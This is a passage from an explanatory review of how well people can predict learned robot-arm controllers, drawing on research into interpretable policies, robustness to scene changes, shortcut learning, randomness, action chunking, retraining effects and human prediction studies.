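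Researchers also use the word in a sense closer to what the woman needs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it means how well a person can predict a model's outputs after receiving explanations of it. The person may have to predict the output for a given input, or how the output would change if the input changed. If the woman has seen the arm carry a leg that sat firmly in the gripper, she would be doing the second task when she predicts what the arm will do with a loose one, and she wouldn't have to do any of its arithmetic.

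A controller that people cannot read could in principle still be predictable. Lipton observes that human beings have none of the forms of transparency he describes, yet the bed-makers and tray-carriers in the joint-action research predict each other well enough. A person would have to learn the controller's behaviour by watching it.

### Does a capable controller have to be opaque?

If readable controllers worked as well as networks, engineers could simply use those. Rudin disputes the common assumption that better performance requires less transparency, calling it a myth. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior arrests. On such data, she argues, simple models often do about as well as complex ones once somebody has prepared the data properly. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared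 differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results exposed mistakes in the data and led to much larger gains.

She is more cautious about computer vision, where she grants that deep networks have major advantages and that interpretability is harder to define. She still thinks that engineers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Rudin and colleagues later called the choice between accuracy and interpretability "a false dichotomy", as *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports. In the same work, they list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten grand challenges, which suggests that they did not consider the matter settled for controllers.

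Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a small tree can always solve a certain class of mazes optimally. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that nobody has shown that these trees are readable. The trees are *oblique*, meaning that each test compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, so a single test can look much like a line of the small network above.

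Kohler and colleagues then took networks that already performed well on a wide range of simulated tasks and trained simpler policies to imitate them, a process called *distillation*. In the version that generally worked best on the simpler control tasks and simulated robots, the simple policy acts, the network supplies the right action for each situation that arises, and the simple policy trains on those corrections. Distillation produced about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. To compare them without human readers, the researchers rewrote each as a plain sequence of Python operations and measured its running time and size. They used running time to estimate the effort of following one decision, and size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

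Relatively readable policies solved the video game Pong and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but none solved the video game Seaquest. Pong has 20 input numbers, HalfCheetah 17 and Seaquest 180, and the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run. No type of policy was best for every task. A tree gave the best balance of performance and readability for Pong, and a small network did for a lunar-landing task.

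A tree can count as having "solved" a task, though, and still score far below the network it was distilled from. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The trees matched the networks on simple tasks, and on one lunar-landing task the tree did better, scoring 233 to the network's 149. On HalfCheetah, however, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. That tree would pass the threshold of 3,000 that Kohler and colleagues used, with little more than half the network's score. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves caused the loss. If so, a tree that matched the network would have to be even larger.

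They also cut branches away to see how small the trees could get. A tree that balances a pole on a cart still worked with six leaves, which is near the strict limit for a readable model. On a second landing task, a tree with 32 leaves scored about 206, compared with about 236 for the full tree, though scores varied widely between attempts. Nobody asked people to read any of these trees, and Ringer and Tokic say that user studies are needed to find out whether trees with fewer leaves are easier to understand. Even a short formula can be hard to read. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives part of a policy for the game Ms. Pac-Man as a weighted sum of eight inputs, about as many as Rudin's limit allows. One of the weights is 0.000277, and few players could work out from that which way to turn.

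None of the controllers in these results worked from images. The simulated robots received exact measurements of their own bodies, and for the video games Kohler and colleagues supplied lists of objects instead of the screen image. A robot at a workbench gets hundreds of thousands of pixel values from its camera, and nobody could interpret a test such as "is pixel 81,204 brighter than 0.4?"

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *ConceptTree* by first turning the image into named concepts. A vision network processes the camera image, and a concept layer converts the result into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as "bread inside microwave". A decision tree with at most seven levels then tests these values and picks the next skill from a fixed list, for example "close microwave". To train the concept layer, they had a large vision-language model label images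 with yes or no for each concept. The robot doesn't need that model after training.

The method was tested on four real manipulation tasks and compared with asking a vision-language model directly for the next skill. The scores measure how far through a task each method got, on average, before its first wrong choice of skill. Both methods also had information from the previous step.

| Task | Vision-language model asked directly | Tree over named concepts |
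|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 68% | 85% |
| Preparing iced cola | 20% | 95% |
| Brewing coffee by hand | 5% | 37% |

This is good evidence that a readable rule for choosing skills need not perform poorly. Wen and colleagues did not compare the tree with a VLA trained on the same tasks, so the result isn't evidence that a readable controller can match one. On the coffee task, the tree went wrong early on average, and its score varied a lot between training runs. People also had to decide on the concepts and skills beforehand, which would be difficult for a robot meant to do whatever it is asked.

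In one of their cases, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree chose to open the door when it should have closed it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the value to 1, the tree chose correctly, so they had found the faulty step and fixed that decision without retraining. But a person can't tell from the tree why the value was 0.555, because it came from the vision network, which is as opaque as any other.

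The separate low-level controller that carries out each skill is also outside the tree. From the tree, the woman could see that the arm was about to fetch the left front leg and which facts about the bench had led to that choice. The tree would not show her the gripper's path or when it would arrive, and she needs to know both to keep her forearm out of the way.

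## Why does the robot behave differently when the scene looks the same?

The woman assembling the chair can't read the arm's controller, so she has to learn its habits by watching. That works only if the arm keeps doing the same thing in the same situation. But the controller responds to its observations, and two scenes that look alike to her can produce very different camera images. The arm's behavior may also vary because the controller uses random numbers, because it is acting on an outdated image, or because an engineer has retrained it since yesterday.

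### Cues that people ignore

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects on a table. Its test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, and many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under controlled changes, called perturbations, to one aspect of the setup at a time. It varied the object layout, camera position, arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise.

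Some of these changes were slight, such as turning the camera by 2 degrees, while others were large, such as doubling its distance from the table. The averages therefore include both changes a person would miss and changes she would see at once. Success rates still fell sharply. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 94% of attempts in the original scenes, but in only about 14% with the camera moved and 6% with the arm starting in a different pose.

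Fei and colleagues also tested what the models relied on. Leaving the instruction blank made little difference to one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they told a VLA to put the salad dressing in a basket but replaced the dressing with soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the object, the arm reached for its usual place and grasped at the air. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters produced nearly the same movement. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the target object was moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4.

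Such a robot repeats its demonstrations, so somebody who knows them can easily predict what it will do. The woman doesn't know them, so she would assume that the arm is reaching for the part she asked for and put her hands where they would be safe if that were true.

### How a policy learns the wrong cue

A policy can come to depend on an irrelevant cue if that cue predicts the right movement throughout the training data. This is called *shortcut learning*. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues demonstrate it on a real arm. They trained the π0 policy further on two sets of demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with one instruction, and the other always paired viewpoint B with another, so the viewpoint predicted the movement just as well as the instruction did. When they put the camera at A and gave the instruction paired with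 B, the arm carried out the task it had learned at A.

Xing and colleagues measure this kind of link by the normalised mutual information between a relevant factor u, such as the instruction, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint. It is 0 if the viewpoint carries no information about the instruction, and 1 if it gives the instruction away completely. For two equally large sets of demonstrations that share no viewpoints and no instructions, it is

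Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures how varied the viewpoints and instructions are within each set by adding up their entropies in bits. With one viewpoint and one instruction per set, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions per set, each entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī is 0.33.

The link also weakens if the sets overlap. When the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success on the untrained combinations rose from 0.2 to 0.75. People who watched the robot also scored how much it relied on the shortcut, and that score fell from 0.6 to 0. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints in simulation from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, a smaller VLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

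These data sets were deliberately extreme. But if the people who trained the chair-building arm happened to demonstrate left legs in the morning and right legs in the afternoon, the light from the window could affect which leg the arm fetches, and the woman would have no reason to suspect it.

### What newer models have improved

Varied training data helps robots handle some changes much better than others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 22% to 30%.

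Newer models handle changes in the robot's starting pose much better too. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, ran π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus scenes. The π0.5 column below pools their counts over all four groups of LIBERO tasks, and the other columns are from Fei and colleagues.

| What changed | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
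| Camera position | 14% | 69% | 56% | 93% |
| Starting pose | 6% | 80% | 22% | 30% |
| Wording of instruction | 59% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| Lighting | 85% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Background | 81% | 96% | 91% | 94% |
| Image noise | 79% | 88% | 79% | 89% |
| Object layout | 69% | 87% | 69% | 78% |

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model has a success rate of 87.8% across all the perturbations, about two percentage points higher than π0.5, and 96.2% when the starting pose is changed. It attributes the gain to a training method that gives more weight to errors along the directions that matter for the robot's actions. The method does not by itself solve the problems caused by changes in viewpoint or large rearrangements of the objects.

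Lighting and background now cause few failures in these simulated tasks, and the starting pose causes far fewer than it used to. Camera position remains a problem for π0.5, which succeeded in only 49% of attempts on the longest tasks when the camera was moved.

### The same success, a different movement

A robot that still completes its task may do so in a different way. To look for such differences, Higham and colleagues kept only the successful runs. They tested π0.5 and VLANeXt on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. VLANeXt is an open-source VLA whose developers had tuned its design for success on LIBERO-Plus. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on only one suite because it failed too often under perturbation to leave enough successful runs.

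They ran each task 50 times in the original scenes and ran every altered version twice, except for changes of object layout, which they ran once. For each successful run they recorded how long it took, how far the hand and the joints travelled, and how much the gripper opened and closed in total. They also computed *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when movement is abrupt. For each task they compared the averages in the altered and original scenes, and they reported the median change over the ten tasks in a suite.

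On the Spatial suite, moving the camera had these effects:

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration of successful runs | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Distance travelled by the hand | +6.1% | −3.0% |
| Average jerk of the hand | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Total gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

π0.5 and VLANeXt were equally robust by success rate, but π0.5 took much longer over the tasks it completed and used its gripper far more. The increase in gripper movement was statistically significant in nine of the ten tasks for π0.5 and in none for VLANeXt. Since π0.5's hand travelled only slightly further, it must have spent most of the extra time moving slowly, pausing or handling the object. In one run that counted as a success, it dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate.

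A robot's movements can change even when its success rate hardly does. With a different background on the same suite, π0.5's success rate fell only from 98.8% to 97.1%, but its successful runs took 10.3% longer and involved 26.4% more gripper movement. For the woman, this would be like seeing the arm fumble the chair legs because somebody had put a new mat on the bench.

Across 63 combinations of model, suite and perturbation, those with larger drops in success rate also tended to show larger changes in how the robot moved when it succeeded. The rank correlations were moderate, at 0.56 for gripper movement, 0.52 for duration and 0.43 for average jerk of the hand. There were clear exceptions. On the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt when the background, camera, starting pose or image noise changed, yet its jerk increased more in all four cases.

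The researchers also measured how much successful runs differed from one another, using the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a run from the middle one. Moving the camera increased this spread in duration, jerk and gripper movement for every model and suite they tested. On the Spatial suite, the spread in duration rose by 142% for π0.5, 58% for VLANeXt and 317% for OpenVLA-OFT.

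Part of that rise may come from the experiment's design. The altered runs pooled many camera positions, so their spread includes differences between positions as well as between repeated runs in one scene. The distinction matters to engineers looking for the cause, but a co-worker who can't tell the positions apart would experience both as inconsistency.

Some perturbations made successful runs more alike. With changed lighting on the Goal suite, the spread in gripper movement fell by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. Higham and colleagues suggest that selection may explain the drop. In the original scenes, a robot might succeed either cleanly or by recovering from a bad grasp. If altered lighting made the recoveries fail, only the clean runs would remain among the successes. The policy may instead have produced a narrower range of movements, and they can't tell from their data which explanation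 is right. If selection is the cause, a robot could look more consistent in its successes while failing more often.

All these runs took place in simulation, and the researchers say it still has to be established whether the effects carry over to physical robots. Their duration measure counts only simulated time, so it leaves out any time a real robot spends waiting for its network. Gripper movement is only a rough sign of repeated grasping. Nobody stood beside the arm, so the results show that its movements changed, but they don't show that a person would have failed to anticipate them.

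### Small errors that grow

A scene that starts out the same can also become unfamiliar because of the robot's own movements. A policy trained by imitation mostly learns what to do along the paths its demonstrators took. If the robot strays slightly, its next observation differs slightly from the training data, and its next movement may be a little worse. Agia lists such compounding errors among the problems of robots used outside the laboratory.

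If each step adds 1 mm of error and also makes the existing error 5% larger, the robot's hand will be 21 cm off course after 50 steps. Without that 5% growth, it would be 5 cm off. If the policy instead corrected 5% of the existing error at each step, the hand would never be more than 2 cm off. The outcome probably depends a good deal on whether the demonstrators showed the robot how to recover from mistakes.

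LIBERO-Plus gives some idea of what happens once an arm is off course, because it starts the arm in poses that the demonstrations did not include. The results for π0 and π0.5 show that models differ enormously in how well they work from these poses. But Fei and colleagues moved the arm themselves and did not measure how far a policy drifts on its own. At the bench, a nudge from the woman's elbow could have the same effect as a changed starting pose, and she might not connect the nudge with what the arm does several seconds later.

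### Random choice among valid movements

Many policies also use random numbers. Like a flow-matching policy, a *diffusion policy* starts from random noise, which it removes in steps. Either kind can in principle respond to the same observation with a different movement if the noise is different. *Joint Flow Trajectory Optimization For Feasible Robot Motion Generation from Video Demonstrations* (2025) gives the simple example of a robot that has to move an object past an obstacle. The robot passes in front of the obstacle or behind it depending on its random starting point, and both routes match demonstrations.

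According to *MOSS* (2026), the noise values that lead to different kinds of movement tend to lie in separate regions with tangled borders. Near such a border, a small difference in the noise could switch the robot from one route to the other. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) describes a lunch-packing policy that moved the food in two different orders from the same start. Only three of its 32 runs succeeded, so this shows that such variation is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

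There is good evidence that a learned policy often has only one way of moving in a given scene, even when several would work. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled many movements from flow-matching policies in situations chosen to be ambiguous, such as one where the robot could push a T-shaped block equally well from the left or the right. The movements formed a single cluster. On the block task, the policy succeeded 97% of the time whether its starting noise was random or fixed at zero. When the researchers averaged 64 sampled movements and had the robot carry out the average, it still succeeded 95% of the time. If the movements had been split between left and right, their average would have fallen somewhere in between and probably failed.

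Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found the same thing even with balanced data. They trained ten diffusion policies on the block task, with equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations in every batch. On average, a policy still used its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs.

According to the researchers, robot movements consist of relatively few numbers, so clockwise and counterclockwise movements overlap once training adds noise to them. The network learns a blend of the two in the overlap and fails to separate them properly as the noise is removed. A small accidental bias from training then sends nearly every run in the same direction. A denoiser that the researchers calculated directly from the demonstrations used both directions about equally, so the imbalance came from what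 the network had learned, not from diffusion itself.

A robot that always goes clockwise is easier to work with until something blocks its way. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a training method that keeps the alternatives available by matching each demonstrated movement with nearby noise. In two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the robot used each of two ways of doing the task equally often. Somebody watching would guess wrong half the time because they can't see the noise, so better training could make this kind of surprise more common.

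### Acting on an old image

Even with no randomness, a robot may seem to ignore what has just happened in front of it. A policy that outputs action chunks predicts H movements (the *prediction horizon*) from one observation, and the robot carries out the first s of them (the *execution horizon*) before it switches to a new chunk.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, studied the effect of s, the number of movements a robot commits to at a time, using a real arm that had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. The arm made 20 movements per second, so s = 15 committed it to 0.75 seconds of movement at a time. On a belt running at 5 cm per second, the cube moves 3.75 cm in that time, compared with 1.25 cm when s = 5. The network also needed about 0.14 seconds to deliver a new movement, during which the cube moved another 0.7 cm.

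For the woman, the execution horizon determines how long the arm can continue as if nothing had happened after a leg slips. It also matters in handovers, where a robot that must finish a chunk of actions may let go too early.

Replanning more often can make a robot perform worse. Li and colleagues compared two versions of π0.5, one trained on their demonstrations for 1,000 further steps and the other for 5,000. The 1,000-step version did best with s = 5, succeeding in 71% of 45 trials, while the 5,000-step version did best with s = 15, at 67%. The 5,000-step version barely moved at the beginning of each chunk, so when it replanned often, it received almost the same image each time, repeated the slow start, and made little progress. Its successful runs took 15.1 seconds on average with s = 5 and 8.6 seconds with s = 15. A person could easily mistake this hesitation for caution, but the cause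 is one number in the robot's settings.

The robot's success also depends on when the network computes the next chunk. In *synchronous* execution, the robot finishes its current chunk and stands still while the network computes the next one. In *asynchronous* execution, the network computes while the robot moves. With s = 10, the synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of trials and the asynchronous ones in 60–75%.

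Asynchronous execution removes the pauses but can introduce jumps, because a new chunk may start away from the arm's current position. Methods that join the chunks smoothly did best. On the fast belt, one of them succeeded in 93% of trials when the arm made 30 movements per second, but in only 13% at 20 per second. Each condition had only 15 trials, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

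*VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) varies the execution horizon during the task, lengthening it while the arm moves freely and shortening it when the arm grasps or places something. That might suit shared work, since the arm would respond fastest when it is handling a part. Li and colleagues tried a different adaptive method, which replans when the network's sampled chunks diverge. It never beat the best fixed horizon, partly because sampling 20 chunks doubled the wait for a new movement. A varying horizon would also change the arm's reaction time from moment to moment, so the woman could not get used to a single one.

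### Changes after retraining

The woman learned what she knows about the arm from one version of its policy, and it may not apply to another. The two versions of π0.5 in the conveyor experiment were trained on the same demonstrations and differed only in how long they were trained, but one of them started each chunk slowly, and they needed different execution horizons.

Engineers can change a robot's habits without meaning to. The ten policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on the block task differed only in the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Some tended to push the block clockwise and others counterclockwise. If an engineer retrained such a robot with a new seed, it might start turning the block the other way while succeeding just as often.

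Deliberate repairs can also have side effects. Li and colleagues left π0.5 unchanged and trained a small additional network to choose its starting noise, aiming to fix particular failures. On the hardest conveyor condition, success rose from none of five trials to nine of 15. Average success over all nine conditions changed by 4 to 20 points, depending on the version and the noise setting, but some conditions got worse. Some of those declines may be chance, since each condition had so few trials. If they are real, an engineer who checks only the average would miss them and approve the update, and a worker used to one of the worsened conditions would find the arm failing more often at something she had learned to rely on.

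## How do people predict a robot, and how often are they right?

The woman building the chair can't see the arm's camera image, its random numbers or its execution horizon, so to predict the arm she has to assume that it has a goal, that it has noticed what is in front of it, and that it resembles other things she has dealt with. People often make these assumptions about one another, and the assumptions also work for many machines. But a learned policy can violate each of them and still finish most of its tasks.

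### Treating the robot as an agent with a goal

If the arm starts moving towards the left front leg, the woman will probably expect it to pick that leg up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. It means treating something as an agent that acts sensibly on its goals and beliefs. She can do this without believing the arm has a mind, just as a chess player can predict a chess program by asking which piece it is trying to capture.

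People also expect agents to be efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa call this the principle of rational action in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*. They cite evidence that people apply it to robots as well as to each other. In one study they cite, six-and-a-half-month-old infants attributed goals to a humanoid robot's movements.

Researchers often model the step from a movement to a goal as *inverse planning*. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer reverses this by starting with what the agent did and asking which goal would have made it sensible. The legibility formula for the two cups does this for paths. More generally, if a robot has taken actions a₁ to a_n in situations s₁ to s_n, the probability of a goal G is

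P(G | a₁, …, a_n) ∝ P(G) · P(a₁ | s₁, G) · … · P(a_n | s_n, G)

Suppose the arm makes two moves to the left. An arm reaching for the left leg would make each such move with probability 0.8, and an arm reaching for the right leg with probability 0.2. If the woman thought both legs equally likely beforehand, she should now give the left one a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

But perhaps a lamp stood in the middle of the bench during the demonstrations, and people always steered the arm left around it. The lamp is now gone, but the arm still swings left whichever leg it is fetching. The two moves are then no evidence of which leg it is fetching, and she should have stayed at 50%. Her reasoning was sound, but it assumed that the arm moves efficiently towards its goal. A policy trained by imitation does that only as far as its demonstrators did.

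People's expectations of a robot also affect how they move around it. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of people walking past an arm that is packing a box, who may pass close by if they are sure it will stay near the box but leave more room if they think it could swing out. In their online experiment, 102 people steered a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. The researchers then used inverse planning to infer from people's moves which kind of robot they thought they were facing. The moves did carry information about this, although the inference was noisy.

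### Guessing what the robot has noticed

To predict an agent, people also need to guess what it knows. If the woman moves the last leg to the other end of the bench, she has to decide whether the arm has registered the change. *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2021) argues that people often can't judge what a robot knows about their shared surroundings, because most of them don't understand how it perceives. A perceptual belief is something the robot knows or believes because of what its sensors detected. The woman could follow a human helper's eyes, but the arm may have one camera on its wrist and another above the bench, and she can't see where either camera's view ends.

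Even perfect knowledge of the cameras would not be enough to predict a learned controller. A policy can receive an image that shows an empty spot and still reach for it, as the VLAs did when researchers removed the target object from the table. People may not expect this, because they usually assume that somebody who looks straight at an object knows what is there. The image may also be most of a second old if the arm is partway through an action chunk. The woman would therefore also have to know which parts of the image affect the movement and when the robot last took one.

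She may also assume that the arm keeps track of what *she* knows. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023), Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs, which are about their environment, and have no working "theory of mind" for representing other people's beliefs. A human helper who saw that she hadn't noticed a leg slipping would call out. An arm that wasn't trained to do this would probably carry on, and she might take the lack of a warning to mean that the leg was secure.

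### Reasoning by analogy

People who meet an unfamiliar machine also compare it with something they know. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (Booth, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes this using Analogical Transfer Theory, an account of learning from cognitive psychology. A person picks a familiar case, matches its parts and relations to those of the new thing, and draws conclusions about what the new thing will do, which she should then check. For a robot, the familiar case could be a person, an animal, a virtual character or an earlier robot.

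A robot's appearance can lead people to compare it with the wrong thing. Booth and colleagues discuss delivery robots that can roll in any direction. If such a robot looks like a car, pedestrians will expect it to move like one and will be surprised when it moves sideways. Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023), in *What you need to know about a learning robot*, add that human-like design and years of misleading portrayals of robots in the media give people false ideas of what robots can do and how they learn. When a robot with eyes doesn't seem to know what the people teaching it want, they tend to add movements to their demonstrations to help it follow, and the robot may learn these movements as part of the task.

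The riskiest conclusion to draw about a learned policy is probably about what it can do. A person who can put a can of soup in the refrigerator can also put a bottle of tea there. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a learned policy that put the soup away in four of five attempts but the tea in only one of five, though with so few attempts the gap could be partly chance. Even the same robot's performance yesterday can be a misleading guide if an engineer has retrained it overnight.

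### Does practice help?

Someone who works with a robot arm every day could replace these assumptions with experience. In 2014, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how well this works, using a robot called HERB that reached for a bottle on a table. To make learning as easy as they could, they showed only this one kind of task, in 13 videos ordered from simple reaches to complex ones. The 25 participants, recruited online, also knew that they were supposed to learn how the robot moves.

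Before and after the videos, each person took the same test on six situations. They looked at a picture of the robot and the bottle, imagined how the arm would move, and described it. Then they watched three clips and chose the one that matched their expectation, or answered "none". The three movements differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or the elbow, so a person who chose wrongly could have been standing in the arm's way.

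The arm's movements came from a planner that minimised a cost. Apart from a term for avoiding obstacles, the cost added up the squared speeds of the joints over the movement:

C = ∫ Σ_j w_j · (speed of joint j)² dt

In the first version, all the weights w_j were equal. The researchers showed a new group of 24 people another version, in which the shoulder had a smaller weight than the wrist. If the weights were 0.5 and 2, for instance, turning the wrist would be penalized four times as much as turning the shoulder at the same speed. The arm's movements looked less natural because they favored the shoulder over the wrist, while people do the opposite when they reach.

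| Robot's movement | Right before practice | Right after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, more natural | 62% | 77% |
| Shoulder favoured, less natural | 34% | 48% |

Picking one of the three videos at random would be right 33% of the time. Practice helped in both cases, but people who had studied the more natural movement were still wrong nearly a quarter of the time, and those who had studied the less natural one were wrong about half the time. The second group had learned something about the robot but still partly expected its arm to move the way they had originally thought it should. When the natural path was among the options after practice, they chose it 48% of the time and the robot's actual path 43% of the time.

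The gains also depended on where the bottle stood. People who had studied the natural movement reached 84% accuracy in situations from the training videos. They did not improve for bottle positions that the videos had left out. Yet most participants felt confident that they could predict the robot and said the videos had helped them with new situations.

The researchers gave other groups more practice, showing them 21 or 29 videos of the less natural movement. Accuracy afterward was no better with 21 videos and was lower with 29. The researchers suspect that people who saw many examples formed a general rule and forgot particular cases, but they don't rule out chance.

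In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023) suspected that people had seen the wrong kind of examples. They drew on Variation Theory, which Booth and colleagues had brought into robotics from education research. Under this theory, learners should first see the same case repeated, then see it beside a contrasting case, then see it in varied settings, and finally see everything vary at once. None of the 35 works on teaching and learning with robots that Booth and colleagues reviewed followed the whole sequence. Dragan and Srinivasa's videos lacked the contrast step, since they never showed how the robot would *not* move. Booth told MIT that such negative examples are very rare in the field because they seem counterintuitive.

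Horter and colleagues chose an arm movement that was hard to foresee, in which the joints turned one after another, starting with the wrist. The test again offered three videos, one of which showed a natural reach. People with no training expected the natural reach and chose it about 90% of the time. As a result, they were right 2.0% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed at random.

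People who trained by watching 14 videos of the arm's real movements got 52.4% right. Another group saw the real movement beside one that started at the shoulder, with a label showing which was correct. They got 70.2% right, although they saw only half as many bottle positions. With about 20 people per group, the overall difference was not statistically significant. The difference in new situations, 50.0% versus 72.4%, was significant, but that test seems to have counted each person twice, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

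The contrast group also had an advantage in the test, because one of the two wrong answers was the shoulder-first movement they had learned to reject. Some of their gain may therefore come from ruling out that answer, and they might do less well if they had to predict where the arm would go without answers to choose from.

Practice can also make people too bold. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. Before practice, they stood about 84 cm away on average, although the arm could reach 114 cm. After practice with the videos, they stood 19 cm closer, and eight of the 16 were too close for the movement the robot was about to make. The researchers suggest that less predictable movement might sometimes be safer because it keeps people at a distance. The evidence for this is weak because the increase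 in overtrust was not quite statistically significant.

All these movements came from planners that moved the arm the same way whenever the situation was the same. A worker who practises with a learned policy may also face movements that change with the lighting, the camera position or random noise, so these results are probably closer to a best case.

### Watching a robot learn

Watching a policy improve might help people understand it better than seeing only the finished policy. In the first study in *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched videos of a software agent learning by trial and error to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was happening. Their comments fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

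In the second study, 34 people watched simulations of a cleaning robot learning to cross a room full of vases and a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine to a patient. They saw three videos of each, from early, middle and late in training, and gave 816 written answers about the four themes. They also estimated how much of its task each robot had learned, and correctly judged that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and that the arm overtook it later.

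So people can see that a policy is improving, but their accounts of why it improves were less reliable. As the robots got better, comments about a lack of knowledge almost disappeared, and some people described the robots as planning ahead. One wrote that the cleaning robot was "Calculating the right path where the dirt is". But that robot had learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every square and picks the action with the highest estimate. If somebody moved a vase into its path, a robot that calculated its route would go around it, but this one would probably follow its stored estimates into the vase until further training changed them.

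The questions may have encouraged such answers, because people were asked directly what goals and knowledge the robot had. In the first study, they were also asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". Hilpert and colleagues recorded what people inferred but did not ask them to predict the robot's next move, so nobody knows whether the people with the more accurate accounts would have predicted it better.

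### Predicting whether the robot will succeed

The most direct evidence about learned policies comes from Sheidlower and colleagues, who asked what people need to know before they let a robot try a task in their home. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or who repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the information. The 16 tasks came from published evaluations of three learned policies, including OpenVLA, and most were kitchen chores such as closing an oven door or moving a banana from the stove to the sink.

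For each task, participants saw a request, a picture of the robot before it started, and some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, how it would most likely fail, its real success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed on that similar task. Every participant saw all 16 combinations, including none of the four, each with a different task. The "estimates" were the robot's measured results on the task, so they were as accurate as the evaluations allowed. After answering questions, participants watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the video at random so that the robot succeeded at each task about as often as it had in the original evaluation.

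Each kind of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, but only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. Sheidlower and colleagues don't report how often people were right without it, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

That 61.9% should be compared with the result of always predicting success, rather than with a coin toss, because the robots succeeded more often than they failed. The 16 success rates range from 20% to 100% and average 65.9%, so a person who ignored all the information and said "success" every time would expect to be right about 66% of the time. Using the rates, she could predict failure for the four tasks with rates of 20% or 40% and would expect to get 76% right.

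| Way of predicting | Expected share right |
|---|---|
| Always "success" | 66% |
| "Success" if the task's own rate is above 50% | 76% |
| "Success" if the similar task's rate is above 50% | 49% |
| "Success" only if the task's own rate is at least 80% | 67% |
| Participants who saw the estimated rate (measured) | 61.9% |

The researchers drew the videos at random, so the actual share of successes in them may have differed from 66% by a point or two. A difference that small would still not make the participants clearly more accurate than someone who always says "success".

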